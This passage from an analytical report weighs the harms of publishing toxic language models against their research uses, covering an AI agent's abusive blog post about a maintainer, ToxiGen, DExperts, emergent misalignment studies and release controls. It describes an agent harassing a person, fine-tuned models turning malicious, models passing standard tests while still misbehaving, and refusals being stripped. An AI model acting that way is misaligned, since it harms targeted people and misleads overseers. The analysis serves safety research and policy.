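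Shambaugh notes that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when someone asks on their websites. He could not test the set-up that MJ Rathbun used, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that an agent can arrive at an abusive post through a series of ordinary steps, without anyone making a request that the model is trained to refuse.

He also overstated how new this kind of attack was, writing that it had become possible only in the previous two weeks, with the release of OpenClaw. OpenClaw had been out since November, and Krebs on Security mentions that established assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do many of the same things. The operator could probably have built something similar with more effort. OpenClaw mainly made the work easy enough for a casual experiment, which is how the operator described the project.

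OpenClaw, which was released for ordinary purposes, also provides for free much of what Kilcher's withheld posting software did. A low estimate of the harm from publishing a harassment model depends partly on nobody supplying easy posting software to go with it, and that assumption is now weaker. But OpenClaw does not supply accounts on sites that ban bots. MJ Rathbun posted on its own blog and on GitHub, where it already had accounts.

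The harm to Shambaugh was real but limited. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and later apologised. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says that he came forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy", but Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found some of the alarmed reactions credulous. The agent published an apology and attacked nobody else.

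Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to cope. He recognised that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger turning up at his home. He had already removed his details from the companies that sell personal information, and he had time to write a rebuttal the same day. He says this worked, at least for now. Someone without those advantages could have suffered much more from the same 1,100-word text.

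### Cases that never reach the record

News coverage from August to early December 2026 does not appear to include any harassment campaign that anyone has traced to a published model. In mid-November Matias (2026), who studies online behaviour at Cornell University, asked on social media for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. He expected such harassment to become more common, but the only case he linked to was Shambaugh's, which was nine months old by then.

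Existing incident collections provide little evidence about abusive bots. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. The kinds it lists include deleted files, break-ins, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. It does not list harassment, though the list may be incomplete.

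It is also unclear whether anyone has used GPT-4chan to harass people since 2022. Neither Siegel nor Graphika mentions the model when discussing 4chan users who build chatbots, but they weren't looking for it. Anyone who started such a project in 2023 or later would have had better models to choose from.

Cases are scarce partly because no company has a log of what a model writes when it runs on someone's own computer. The victim sees the messages and the platform sees the accounts, but neither can usually tell which model produced the text. Recorded Future learned what it did about CopyCop because Dougan gave interviews and his sites published the model's mistakes. A stalker who sends short messages and keeps quiet about it would give investigators neither kind of evidence. Police may seize a computer in a stalking case, but prosecutors have to prove who was responsible for the messages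 and have little reason to establish where the model came from.

Many victims of abusive bots probably never have their cases documented. Under one of Shambaugh's blog posts, an anonymous commenter describes deleting a social media page after a stalker targeted it with about 300 bots, which were programmed with the commenter's personal information and sent insults. The commenter says the police weren't equipped to help and the websites didn't care. Nobody has verified this account, and the commenter doesn't say what the bots ran on. If it is accurate, the comment is the only public record of this large campaign.

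The cases that reach the public are not typical. Security companies write about large, foreign or shocking operations, and both Recorded Future and Graphika sell services to organisations that worry about them. Shambaugh's story spread partly because programmers all over the world use his software. Some supposed bots may also be people. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots accounted for 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Nobody can tell from these reports how common abusive bots are, or what share of them use published models.

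A short calculation shows how little the absence of traced campaigns proves. Suppose that each campaign using a published model has a chance *d* of coming to light and being traced to that model, independently of the others. If there are *N* campaigns, the chance that none is ever traced is

(1 − *d*)^*N*,

which falls below 5% only when *N* is greater than about 3/*d*. If one campaign in ten would be traced, a complete absence of traced cases makes more than about 30 campaigns unlikely. If only one in a hundred would be, that limit rises to about 300, and 100 campaigns would still have a 37% chance of leaving no traced case at all. Nobody knows the true value of *d*, but for a person who runs a model at home and harasses one former partner, it is probably very low.

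## What toxic models and data are good for in research

The benefits of publication are much better documented than the harms, because researchers who use a toxic model or dataset usually cite it in a paper, whereas a stalker who uses one tells nobody. Simply counting the known cases on each side would therefore bias the comparison towards publishing. But the papers do show what each piece of research needed. For some, a description of the method was enough, while others needed a dataset or the weights of a toxic model, which an author can often supply on request without publishing them.

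### Training detectors on generated hate speech

Toxicity detectors learn from labelled examples, but collections of real posts have gaps. People often collect hateful posts by searching for keywords, which misses hostility that contains no slurs. Most posts about minority groups in these collections are hateful. In one, over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A detector could score well on that collection by treating the word "Jewish" as a sign of hate, but it would then flag harmless posts by and about Jewish people.

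In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to fill these gaps, generating 274,186 short statements about 13 groups, including Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with physical disabilities. They aimed for equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements about each group, so that the group's name would not predict the label. About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swear words. People who judged a sample of 792 statements thought humans had written about 90% of them.

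Hartvigsen and colleagues then further trained two existing detectors on these statements and tested them on three collections of human-written text. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Human-written test collection | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
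|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Both detectors improved on every collection, but neither became reliable. Even at the best score, 0.71, the detector ranked a pair of texts wrongly 29% of the time. Faulty labels may be part of the reason, because Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement by what they had asked GPT-3 to write rather than by what it wrote. In a small check of their main method, people agreed with 95% of the "harmless" labels but only 68% of the "hateful" ones.

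Hartvigsen and colleagues accepted that people could use their methods to spread machine-generated hate speech, but argued that "ignoring this possibility does not make it go away". In a blog post quoted in The Gradient, they wrote that the methods offered "far greater value in helping to combat such language". The improved detectors are evidence of that value, but the researchers don't estimate the harm the methods could do in either passage.

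They published the statements, the code and the two improved detectors. They could not publish GPT-3, the model that wrote the hate speech, because OpenAI kept its weights private. According to The Gradient, people who wanted the dataset had to fill in a form stating their intentions. The Gradient also lists three other papers on generating hate speech to train detectors. None of those projects released a toxic model either.

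Later researchers could use the statements without the model. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) used 250,951 of them to test a program that identifies which group a post attacks. A second test used the 1,608 human-rated statements that remained after removing those on which the raters disagreed. The second test was possible only because Hartvigsen and colleagues had also published the ratings, which let others work around some of the faulty labels.

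### Subtracting what a toxic model has learned

Researchers can use a toxic model's next-word probabilities to work out which words another model should avoid. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that people had labelled toxic, and another copy on harmless comments. Whenever an ordinary model is about to choose a word, their program adjusts the model's probability *P* using the probability from the non-toxic copy, *P*⁺, and the probability from the toxic copy, *P*⁻:

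new probability ∝ *P* × (*P*⁺ / *P*⁻)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Liu and colleagues mostly used α = 2. Suppose an ordinary model gives two words equal probability, but the toxic copy gives the first word twice the probability that the non-toxic copy does, and gives the second word half. With α = 2, the program divides the first word's probability by four and multiplies the second's by four, so the chance of choosing the first word over the second falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 17.

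Liu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 harmless openings, with 25 continuations of each. The share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. The method worked about as well on a small version of GPT-3 (from 51.5% to 11.1%), although the researchers had no access to its weights and could see only its 100 most likely next words. Human judges rated the adjusted text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse, probably because most single continuations from GPT-2 are harmless anyway.

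The toxic copy accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity. When Liu and colleagues generated text from the non-toxic copy alone, the share was still 46.4%. When they subtracted the toxic copy's predictions without using the non-toxic copy, it fell to 19.1%, though the text became less fluent and varied. The toxic copy also did not need to produce fluent text itself. The smallest version reduced toxicity slightly more than the largest, and training on only about 650 toxic comments matched the best rival method. So the fluency that would make a toxic model useful to someone running a bot adds little to its value for reducing toxicity.

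Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the change that toxic training makes to the weights instead. If θ stands for the original weights and θ_toxic for the weights after toxic fine-tuning, the new weights are

θ_new = θ − λ × (θ_toxic − θ),

where λ sets how much of the change to subtract. If toxic training raised one weight from 0.30 to 0.34, for example, a λ of 0.5 would move it to 0.28. In 1,000 samples from a large version of GPT-2, the toxic share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with only a slight loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning on harmless comments reduced it only to 1.8%. The edited model also runs as fast as the original, whereas DExperts has to run three models for every word.

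This simple subtraction has not worked as well on newer models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that, on Llama-2-7B, subtraction could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. Part of the change from toxic training also occurs in other kinds of fine-tuning, so subtracting the whole change removes useful abilities. The researchers got better results by first removing the part that the toxic change shared with seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels. They downloaded those seven from Hugging Face but made the toxic one themselves, using ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Others had released these datasets to detect and measure toxicity, but anyone can use them to train a toxic model.

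The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of subtraction as a way to remove a behaviour without needing bad examples. That holds only if somebody has already published a badly behaved version of the same base model. Otherwise researchers have to collect bad examples and train one themselves. A published toxic model would save them this work until they switched to a different base model.

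Developers can also get toxic examples from the model they want to improve. In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to produce toxic replies when given a signal, then trained it to avoid them. On a test set of conversations designed to provoke it, its share of toxic replies fell from 13.3% to 1.2%. Part of that drop reversed toxicity that Kim and Lee had added, since a version without the toxic examples started at 4.7%. A standard training method reduced that version's share to 0.1%, but left it giving evasive answers 56% of the time, compared with 34% for Kim and Lee's model. The research didn't require anyone to publish a toxic model, but it did use a published set of unsafe conversations.

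### Adding toxic text to the training data

Developers usually filter toxic text out of pre-training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that this makes toxicity harder to control later. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in the numbers it computes while processing text. If it was trained on few examples of toxicity, the direction for toxicity may overlap with those for unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity would then disturb them too. More examples should make the direction more distinct.

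Li and colleagues tested this by training small models, with about a billion weights each, on a fixed amount of clean web text and increasing amounts of 4chan posts. The posts came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, the dataset Kilcher had used, and made up 0% to 25% of the training data. The researchers trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance. They then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from toxicity as it generates text.

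The table below shows some of their results for the clean model and the model trained on 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text on average. Lower is better in every column.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
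| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The 4chan posts made the unsteered model more toxic, as expected, but also easier to correct. With weak steering, the 4chan model does better in all three columns than the clean model does with medium steering. Strong steering gives the lowest toxicity but damages the model. At a loss of 2.60, a model typically gives the right next word a probability of about 7.4%, compared with only 4.0% at a loss of 3.23.

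The 4chan posts also helped with a common form of training on human preferences. After that training, the 10% model scored 27.45 on the ToxiGen prompts and the clean model scored 38.86. With ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, their scores differed by less than two points.

These models were very small, and Li and colleagues scored the output only with Perspective API. The best proportion of 4chan data may also differ in other settings, since steered toxicity rose again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data. The method is riskier for open-weight models because steering happens while the model runs. People with a downloaded copy could leave it out and have a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data.

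Li and colleagues needed the /pol/ posts, but GPT-4chan would not have helped them because they had to control how much toxic text a model was trained on from the start. Kilcher had further trained an existing model on the posts.

### How narrow training produces broadly hostile behaviour

Some researchers need a badly behaved model to study how it came to behave that way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

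In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers can make it behave badly in other ways too. One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains, and the fine-tuning strengthens the villains because they would give such answers. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature they called a "toxic persona", which was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice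 in the fine-tuned versions.

The feature could help developers catch bad training data, because it became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the usual tests still showed no misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model that had learned to write insecure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about simple repairs. Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the instructions suggested a programming task. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought such a model was safe.

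Wang and colleagues could examine GPT-4o's internals because they worked at OpenAI. Outsiders can fine-tune some closed models through a company's service but cannot see the weights, so Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with as few as 14 billion weights, and that 99% of the answers were still coherent.

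In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used Turner's published datasets to fine-tune three copies of an open-weight model with three billion weights, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they looked for the five attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contributed most to the misalignment. Three of the five were the same in every copy.

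When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of those five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Replacing random heads instead gave rates of 55.3% and 33.5%. The test used only nine questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the study is a good example of what people outside the big laboratories can do with a published dataset and an ordinary open-weight model.

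Other follow-up work depended on published data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained the closed model GPT-4.1 on Betley's insecure code and had it write lists of numbers. Training another model on those lists could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and linked the features behind the misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. They could do this only because the documents came from an open collection of pre-training text.

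Independent checks have also shown that the effect does not occur in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. The researchers trained each model twice and called the effect consistent only if it appeared both times. They also cite a study that found no misalignment after training the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on insecure code. People might well have assumed that every model was equally vulnerable if OpenAI alone had been able to run these experiments.

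### Which of these uses needed toxic weights

The table below gives the least that other researchers needed for each use, and what a finished toxic or misaligned model would have added.

| Use | Least that other researchers needed | What finished weights would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing detectors | Labelled statements | Little, since users would still have to generate and label text |
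| Steering with a toxic model while writing | The paper and a set of toxic comments | Less training, and an exact replication |
| Subtracting toxic training from the weights | The paper, toxic text and an ordinary open-weight model | Less training, but only for people using the same base model |
| Adding toxic text to pre-training | A large collection of toxic text | Nothing |
| Studying emergent misalignment | Training examples, and either an open-weight model or a company's fine-tuning service | Less training, and a chance for several teams to examine the same model |

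All of these uses were possible without someone else's finished toxic model, though having one would have saved time in three of them. Ordinary open-weight models were much harder to do without, because researchers could not have edited weights or examined a network's internals through a company's interface.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) is one clear case of later research using toxic weights that others had published. It used the toxic and non-toxic models from DExperts, unchanged, five years after the original paper. On a small version of GPT-2, the method cut toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero but made text generation take ten times as long. That delay would be a serious drawback in a chatbot and is one reason the method might not suit a commercial product, despite its good scores.

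They also tried prompts from ToxiGen, where 1.5% of the continuations were toxic, and concluded that the method is weaker against subtle hate. The evidence for this is thin. They scored the text with Perspective API, which is known to miss the toxicity in some of ToxiGen's statements, so the true figure may be higher. They also give no result for GPT-2 without the method on the same prompts, so the 1.5% doesn't show how much the method helped.

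Having the original weights made this a cleaner replication. If the results had differed from those of Liu and colleagues, Surana and colleagues could have ruled out differences in training as the cause. But reusing the weights cannot show whether the training is repeatable, which would require training the models again from the comments. A registration form would probably not have stopped three university researchers from getting the weights, but having to email the original team might have, since people change jobs and stop answering questions about old papers.

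Researchers can make many useful checks without a model's weights. Critics could tell that GPT-4chan was not especially truthful by comparing its published truthfulness score with the score for random guessing. Because Ilharco and colleagues had published their formula for simple subtraction, other researchers could try it on a newer model, Llama-2-7B, and discover its weakness there.

Kilcher defended the release of GPT-4chan partly by saying it would be useful for research. Kurenkov agreed in The Gradient that researchers could use it to generate extra training data for detectors, and that a finished model would save them some time and resources. It could also have served as the toxic model in either subtraction method, at least for improving GPT-J. But DExperts worked just as well with a far smaller toxic model. Detectors also mainly needed more examples of subtle hate, and GPT-4chan's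 output was mostly blatant.

Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan within days, so finding few papers that used the model would not prove it had no research value. Still, anyone with the skill to do this research could have made a similar model from GPT-J and the /pol/ posts. The part of Kilcher's project that would have been hard to recreate was the log of the bots' exchanges with real users, which he offered only on request.

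## Limiting access: what authors, hosts and laws can do

Most research on toxicity needs a method, a dataset or an ordinary open-weight model, so authors can usually withhold a toxic model's weights without hindering other researchers much. They can also release them with conditions. The table below lists the main choices, from strictest to loosest.

| Form of release | Whom it stops | Research it still allows | How it fails |
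|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without weights | People who can't train a model themselves | Rebuilding the model and testing the method | Someone with the skill rebuilds the model and publishes it |
| Hosted access only | Anyone the operator turns away or cuts off | Testing the model's replies, but not studying its weights | Users get round the filters, or the operator closes the service |
| Gated download | Casual users and people who won't give their names | Nearly everything, for those who get in | One person who gets in passes on the file |
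| Staged release | Everyone, until the next stage | Early work on smaller versions | Somebody else releases an equivalent first |
| Licence with forbidden uses | People and companies with something to lose in court | Nearly everything | Abusers ignore it, and the author can't see what they do |
| Open release with a warning | Hardly anyone | Everything | People click past the warning |

### Hosted access, gates and licences

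Filters alone are unreliable, but an operator who keeps a model on a server can also watch how people use it. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%. Most attackers would therefore fail several times first, and an operator who noticed the failures could close the account.

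Filters also block legitimate work. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters rejected requests that contained real attack commands. Staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the attackers' data in-house (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Researchers who use a hosted model to sort real threats may run into the same problem. An author who hosts a toxic model could avoid it by checking researchers' identities and leaving the filters off.

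Gated downloads work best when few people get in. Suppose that each person who receives the file has a chance *r* of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people all keep it to themselves is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

If *r*, the chance that any one recipient leaks the file, is one in a thousand, a group of 20 researchers has a 98% chance of keeping it private. For 1,400 people, roughly the number of downloads GPT-4chan had before Hugging Face blocked it, the chance is only 25%. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA weights, but they leaked after about a week.

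Some access conditions are only a formality, because the person who uploads a model to Hugging Face can choose them. Stokel-Walker found an uncensored model whose creator asks visitors to accept conditions before downloading it, but also advertises that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Licences can forbid particular uses. Under the OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, users lose the right to a model if they use it for a listed purpose, such as making realistic fakes of people without disclosing that they are fake. The share of model pages on the site with such a licence rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of how hosting sites police models. A licence might well deter a company that runs a chat-character app, since it has an address and paying customers,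 but it would hardly have deterred Florence, who was already committing crimes and hiding his identity.

A warning does even less to stop abusers. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag that authors can add to show visitors a notice until they click a button. The notice helps people who might otherwise open the page by accident.

### The staged release of GPT-2

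OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It also wanted time to study each version before releasing the next, and time for the public to get used to distrusting what they read.

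OpenAI gave four research organisations access to GPT-2 under a legal agreement, through a protected interface, or both. One was the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, which tested how extremists might use the model. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that the center's researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 to write convincing extremist manifestos. But fine-tuning took hours without first-rate hardware, and a version that wrote white-supremacist propaganda could not easily be switched to Islamist propaganda.

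OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They attribute the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's own warning may have given some people the idea. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and organised criminals would have been much harder to spot.

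Two other developments made it easier to release the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell University found that each increase in the model's size did less than the one before to make its text convincing to readers. Students were also building their own versions. One in Munich decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that keeping the model secret would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce it anyway.

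For the invented harassment model from earlier, a nine-month delay would prevent harm to about 765 people if nobody else released an equivalent, but to only 255 if somebody did so after three months. Both figures assume that abusers don't simply wait for the release.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger for publicity. They were largely right about GPT-2 itself. Even its full version had only a quarter as many weights as GPT-J, which Kilcher used three years later, and no major abuse campaign appears to have depended on it. But OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse to expect. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3* found in 2020 that GPT-3 could write consistent extremist text without hours of fine-tuning, and networks such as CopyCop now fill fake news sites with AI-written articles.

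The idea of releasing models in stages has outlasted the argument over GPT-2. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of access for advanced models, in which developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Such evidence is a better reason to move to the next stage than the passage of time. For a harassment model, though, it would be hard to produce, because nobody has measured how much these models help abusers.

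### How hosts judge a model

Authors usually publish on somebody else's site, so the host can impose restrictions they didn't choose. Hugging Face had no content policy for such cases when it had to decide what to do about GPT-4chan. It wrote one in August 2022, with rules for comments but no stated principles for judging models. The company extended the rules to models in June 2023. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it said consent would be a core value, including consent to how people's identities appear.

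Hugging Face's current policy bans content that promotes hate speech or involves harassment or bullying, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. If users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask the author to add a gate or make it private, or disable access altogether. A threatening comment clearly breaks the policy, but it is less clear whether a file of weights does if nobody has yet used it to threaten anyone.

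Gorwa and Veale distinguish three ways to judge a model: by what its author intended, by what people have done with it, or by what people could do with it. They compare these to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability.

Intention is the easiest to check, since hosts can often infer it from a model's name and description. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others by the same creator that were described only as "unrestricted" or "abliterated". The company may have judged these models by their marketing, but Stokel-Walker also found models from other creators that were openly advertised for hacking and still available in November. The company did not explain the difference. Even if it enforced a rule about marketing consistently, the main effect would be that authors chose less explicit names.

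Hosts rarely learn what people do with a downloaded model, and acting on misuse they do know about can be controversial. In 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to break into Microsoft's email servers, because hacking groups were already exploiting the same flaws. Security researchers objected that publishing such code after a fix is normal practice. GitHub first proposed a ban on tools that support ongoing attacks, then settled on a narrower rule against using its own servers to deliver malware in such attacks. A similar rule for harassment would let a host shut down a demo that powers an abusive bot, but the model's weights could stay online.

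A rule based on what a model can output would be far too broad, because almost any capable model can write an insult. A host could instead compare how often models comply with abusive requests. Sokhansanj found such a wide gap between altered and unaltered models that this test would probably identify most uncensored ones. Testing every model would be a big job, since Hugging Face has more than three million, according to Huang's (2026) announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. But a few accounts supply most of the downloads of altered models, so a host could start with those. The host still couldn't tell from a high score whether a model's author was a researcher, a novelist or a stalker.

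Hosts can also look for uncensored models by checking how authors made them. Lin and colleagues proposed a program that uses the parent models and training data listed on Hugging Face to infer which models are probably uncensored. For example, it could flag a harmlessly named model if its author had trained it on data with the refusals removed. The program depends on authors describing their work honestly, so it would miss models whose authors left those details blank.

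GitHub now considers several kinds of evidence together, including how a project is configured and marketed, what it links to, and what help its maintainers give users. That is probably the most sensible approach, since a maintainer coaching users in stalking is better evidence of a project's purpose than the model's name. But the rule covers only three uses of language models and other generative tools: child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda, and sexual images of people without their consent. It doesn't cover harassing text, although GitHub's general rules against harassment may apply.

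Licences can also lead hosts to remove models under rules the hosts would not have written themselves. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that generated audio of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing, because its creator had used software whose licence prohibited political activity. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such audio as legitimate satire.

### What happens after a removal

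The best test of whether removal works comes from image models. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing them, banned models designed to recreate real people, after pressure from its payment processors. Researchers found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had begun saving copies before the ban took effect, and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. They also shared a tool for moving the models in batches.

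The uploaders gave the models names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People who wanted one had to know about a separate website, which listed the models under their old names and linked to the new copies. Removal therefore made the models harder to find by chance, but did not get rid of them. The copies 404 Media found amounted to only about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, though there may be more.

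Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would act. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company had removed some, but not all, of the models Transformer had sent it, and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A year later, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers were still finding many models on the site that could make pornographic deepfakes. Weak enforcement seems to explain these repeated failures at least as much as the difficulty of the task does.

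A host can at least recognise exact copies of a deleted model by their *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents that is always the same for identical files. The researchers who studied Civitai had a list of hashes for the deleted models, and Hugging Face could have used such a list to look for copies. But changing a single character in a file changes its hash, and so does converting the model to another format, which people do routinely.

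Hosts don't always use hashes to find copies, even when the case for removal is clear. In November 2026, after a security company found five models carrying malware or hidden instructions, Hugging Face disabled them. An identical copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama, with 173 downloads listed. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified the copy by its hash. If hosts shared lists of removed files, they could catch at least re-uploads of unchanged files.

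Removing a model can still reduce harm when copies exist, mainly by deterring people who would not look for a copy. In the invented example, if removal cut the success rate of unskilled people from 0.5% to 0.3%, there would be 100 fewer victims a year, even if every skilled abuser had a copy. Removal also takes the model out of search results and takes down any demo on the site. It probably helps less with text models than with models of a particular celebrity, because someone who wants abusive text can switch to almost any uncensored model.

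### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* update calls this "defence-in-depth". A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards in its weights, and people can now remove refusals in minutes. Those safeguards can still prevent some accidental abuse when someone runs the original model unaltered, but they won't stop a person who has decided to harass somebody.

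Developers can make a safeguard last longer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Researchers have tried this for biology by removing documents about dangerous pathogens from the pre-training data. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then supply it, which is much harder than removing a refusal. The method suits biology because the dangerous information is specialised and a model can do most other things without it.

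Writing abuse takes very little specialised knowledge. A model that can write a love letter and a complaint to the council already has most of the language for a threat, and a stalker supplies the victim's name and address. Even the model that Li and colleagues trained without 4chan posts was far from free of toxicity. Adding toxicity back also takes little data, since a few hundred comments were enough for Liu and colleagues to make a toxic copy of GPT-2.

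Filtering might still keep a model from learning a hateful forum's slang or coded insults, and so make its posts there less convincing. But it would also make the model worse at recognising those terms, which is a real loss for moderators. Filtering therefore seems a poor choice against most harassment.

Other defences don't depend on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes measures that governments and others could consider, but makes no specific recommendations to developers or hosts. For AI-generated crime and manipulation, the measures include public education, labels on generated content, systems for telling people about fakes, and legal liability for those who make or spread fakes without disclosing them. Such measures may matter more for open-weight models, whose misuse is harder to prevent and trace, according to the summary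 in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well these measures work for AI. Labels mainly protect against deception, and a labelled threat can still do harm. Labels may reassure some victims, though, as Shambaugh was reassured to know that software had written the attack on him.

### What the law covers

The law mostly punishes people who harass others, whatever tools they use. Massachusetts prosecutors charged Florence with cyberstalking without needing a special law on chatbots. Someone who knowingly gave a stalker a model to use on a victim could be liable in many countries for helping. An author who publishes a model for anyone to download is much less directly involved in the crime.

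A few laws do cover tools. Since 1998, American copyright law has prohibited offering the public technology designed to bypass copy protection. Such rules are hard to apply. In 2020, GitHub removed a popular program for downloading videos after a complaint from the recording industry, then restored it on legal advice that the program did not break the rule.

British law goes further for the most serious material. It already treats data that someone can convert into an indecent fake photograph of a child much like the photograph itself, and Gorwa and Veale think some image models would qualify. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, includes an offence specifically for AI tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. Text models could fall under counter-terrorism law, which covers information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack. Gorwa and Veale think a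 language model that can rephrase a terrorist training manual would probably meet that standard.

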